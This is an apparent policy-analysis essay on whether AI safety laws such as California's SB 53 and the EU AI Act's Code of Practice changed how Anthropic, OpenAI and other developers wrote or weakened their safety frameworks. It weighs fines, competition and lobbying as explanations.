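Anthropic had expected more from SB 53. When it endorsed the bill in September 2025, it warned that without the law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. In December, it wrote that the law would prevent transparency practices from later being "abandoned quietly". Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it did so openly and said it would publish more about its risks, which is roughly what one would expect from a disclosure law.

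### Did enforcement lead companies to promise less?

A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason not to make it. If this strongly influenced companies, they would keep their legally binding documents vague and make their firmest promises elsewhere, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done.

A company that feared enforcement would write a thin document for the regulator and keep using its older, more detailed one, but so would a company that only wanted to save effort on paperwork. If both are equally likely to do this, a thin compliance framework doesn't help show which motive a company had. Better evidence of fear of enforcement would be a company dropping a firm promise because it had become enforceable. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but from a document that SB 53 did not directly enforce.

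#### Amodei's defence

On 21 October 2026, Amodei replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin's nine criticisms of Anthropic included the end of its promise to pause and its weaker compliance framework, which he said had no binding provisions on internal use of models. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reproduces his post.

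Flexibility could mean being able to respond to new evidence or being protected from a prosecutor who reads an old promise literally. Both may have mattered to Anthropic, but the word alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

Amodei's stronger argument was a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was to hold back its Mythos-class models, which it first had in February, from general release until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that, until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

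This is good evidence that a company can promise less and still hold back a model. Anthropic waited for months because of the danger from cyber operations, which version 3 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covers. The Code might also have influenced the delay, because Anthropic had signed it and cyberattacks are one of the four risks that signatories must assess, but Amodei's account doesn't settle whether it did.

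Anthropic's non-binding goals have also led to real work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company met its goal of matching or outdoing its bug bounty participants at getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters. It did this with an automated system, which it compared with bounties it had run between April and September. However, Anthropic graded its own work and chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching.

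Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. If that is right, it counts against the idea that Anthropic mainly feared enforceable promises, although a company can support a strict law and still commit to as little as possible to limit its own legal risk.

### What a broken promise costs

A company with annualised revenue of $50 billion could be fined at most $1 million per violation under SB 53, or 0.002% of its revenue. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for the same company.

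The European figure needs correcting because the Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year, while annualised revenue projects a company's current pace over a full year. A fast-growing company might now be earning at a rate of $50 billion a year but have taken in only $15 billion the year before. Its maximum fine would be $450 million.

Suppose this developer can earn an extra $200 million by breaking its rules to release a model a month early. The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be for the expected fine to equal that gain.

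| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Even certainty would not be enough |
| AI Act, previous turnover of $15 billion | $450 million | 44% |
| AI Act, previous turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 13% |

SB 53's fine is too small to explain much by itself, because it gives a company little reason either to keep an expensive promise or to delete one. European fines are large enough to matter, but vague promises offer less protection from them. A signatory to the Code that removes a limit from its framework must still find the risk acceptable under Measure 4.2, and the AI Office can ask how it reached that conclusion.

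The calculation leaves out several costs. Under SB 53, skipping a promised test on ten models might count as one violation or ten. A misleading statement about a voluntary framework could also bring a penalty, so moving a promise into one wouldn't remove all the legal risk. In Europe, losing permission to sell a model could cost more than the fine.

Reputation matters too, especially for a company that markets itself as careful. A finding that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules would be embarrassing even if the fine were tiny. The company might lose customers and staff, and legislators might trust its advice less.

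A false safety claim may cost even more under securities law. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its filing warned that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors can sue over materially false statements in such a filing. *Two Anthropics*, by Dubach, puts the company's value before the filing at $380 billion. If a false claim about safety came to light and took 1% off that value, shareholders would lose $3.8 billion, or 3,800 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

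This could make a company promise less in every public document, whether or not California enforces it. But Anthropic filed eight months after it dropped the pause, so the filing is more likely to affect its next revision than to have caused the last one.

### Causes outside the rules

The growing capability of Anthropic's models can explain both its caution in 2025 and its retreat in 2026. The models had reached Karnofsky's "grey zone", in which Anthropic could show neither that the biological risk was low nor that it was high. Laboratory trials did little to settle the question, partly because more powerful models become available before the trials finish.

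Anthropic's old policy required stronger safeguards when the evidence was inconclusive. Anthropic could provide the ASL-3 protections with reasonable effort, so it did. It thought the protections for the next levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, so it changed the policy. The evidence was inconclusive both times, but the required protections had become much harder to provide. OpenAI's decisions on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.3-Codex followed the same pattern.

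Competition is one reason caution was expensive. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their frameworks "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. Their prediction came 14 months before Newsom signed SB 53, and the later retreats at four companies fit it well. But competition does not explain why Anthropic held back Mythos, unless the company expected a reputation for safety to be worth more than the lost sales.

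One company's retreat can also encourage others to do the same. Williams and Freund worried that rivals would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But version 3.0 cannot have caused OpenAI's exception for careless competitors, because OpenAI had added it ten months earlier.

#### When companies shape the law

Companies also influence lawmakers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and other developers already followed, and has since written that the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. Karnofsky says this happens because policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety measure will slow the industry down, which makes it easier to require something companies already do.

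Anthropic also takes some credit for its rivals' frameworks, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within months of its own. Dubach points out that pressure from regulators could also explain the similarity. For instance, the British government asked several companies for their safety policies the same month that Anthropic published the first framework.

A law that copies what the best companies already do may work without changing those companies much. Its effects should be easiest to see among companies that had done less. xAI is a possible example, because it published its fuller framework in August 2025, just after it signed the Code's safety chapter and in the month the AI Act's duties for new models began. But xAI was also months late in delivering what it had promised in Seoul, so the AI Act may only have added to the pressure xAI was already under.

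Companies are now trying to shape the next laws more directly. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, July 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs urged states to pass laws that mirror one another and require frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond such essentials. OpenAI's federal blueprint, published in June, would turn the state laws into federal law and then override them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it would also require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation was late.

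Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests. It later turned its ideas into a draft bill for a few congressional offices, according to a statement by its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Congress passes a bill that resembles either company's proposal, a close match between the law and that company's framework will be weak evidence that the law changed the company.

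### Which explanation fits which document

| Document | Most likely cause | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP 2.0, October 2024 | Trouble with its preset tests | Fairly strong. Anthropic described the problem itself, and SB 53 and the Code did not exist yet |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Experience with testing, and competition | Moderate. A draft of the Code was already public |
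| Google DeepMind's version 3.0, September 2025 | The Code may have led it to cover manipulation | Weak. The Code lists this risk and came out two months earlier, but there is no other sign of a link |
| Anthropic's compliance framework, December 2025 | SB 53 and other legal duties | Strong for why the document exists, but weak for why it is thin |
| Anthropic's RSP 3.0, February 2026 | Inconclusive tests, costly safeguards and competition | Fairly strong. Work on it began before SB 53 required frameworks |
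| OpenAI's compliance framework, May 2026 | The Code for the written justification, and OpenAI's older framework for most thresholds | Strong for the wording, but no release decision is known to have changed |

The AI Office may already have evidence of whether the Code changes companies' decisions. A Model Report might show that a company found a risk unacceptable, added a safeguard and repeated its assessment. The Office could then ask whether the company's voluntary framework would have required the same safeguard. Release dates could also provide evidence, because if Measure 4.2 delays models, some should reach Europe later than the United States. However, companies may also delay European launches because of privacy or copyright rules.

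Internal drafts would be the best evidence of whether companies promise less because they fear enforcement. A lawyer's note advising a company to remove a limit because the Attorney General could enforce it would be hard to explain any other way. Such notes are usually confidential, so outsiders may have to rely on what companies do when the law changes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will let a second state enforce frameworks. If companies then remove precise promises from their compliance frameworks while their models and rivals stay much the same, fear of enforcement will become a more convincing explanation.

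A strict federal law could show whether a company dropped its promise to pause mainly because of competition or because it feared being held to its word. Anthropic says it cannot promise to wait while careless rivals carry on. If Congress made every American developer meet the same standard, and foreign rivals were far behind, a company worried mainly about competition should be willing to restore its promise, while one that mainly feared being held to it would still refuse.
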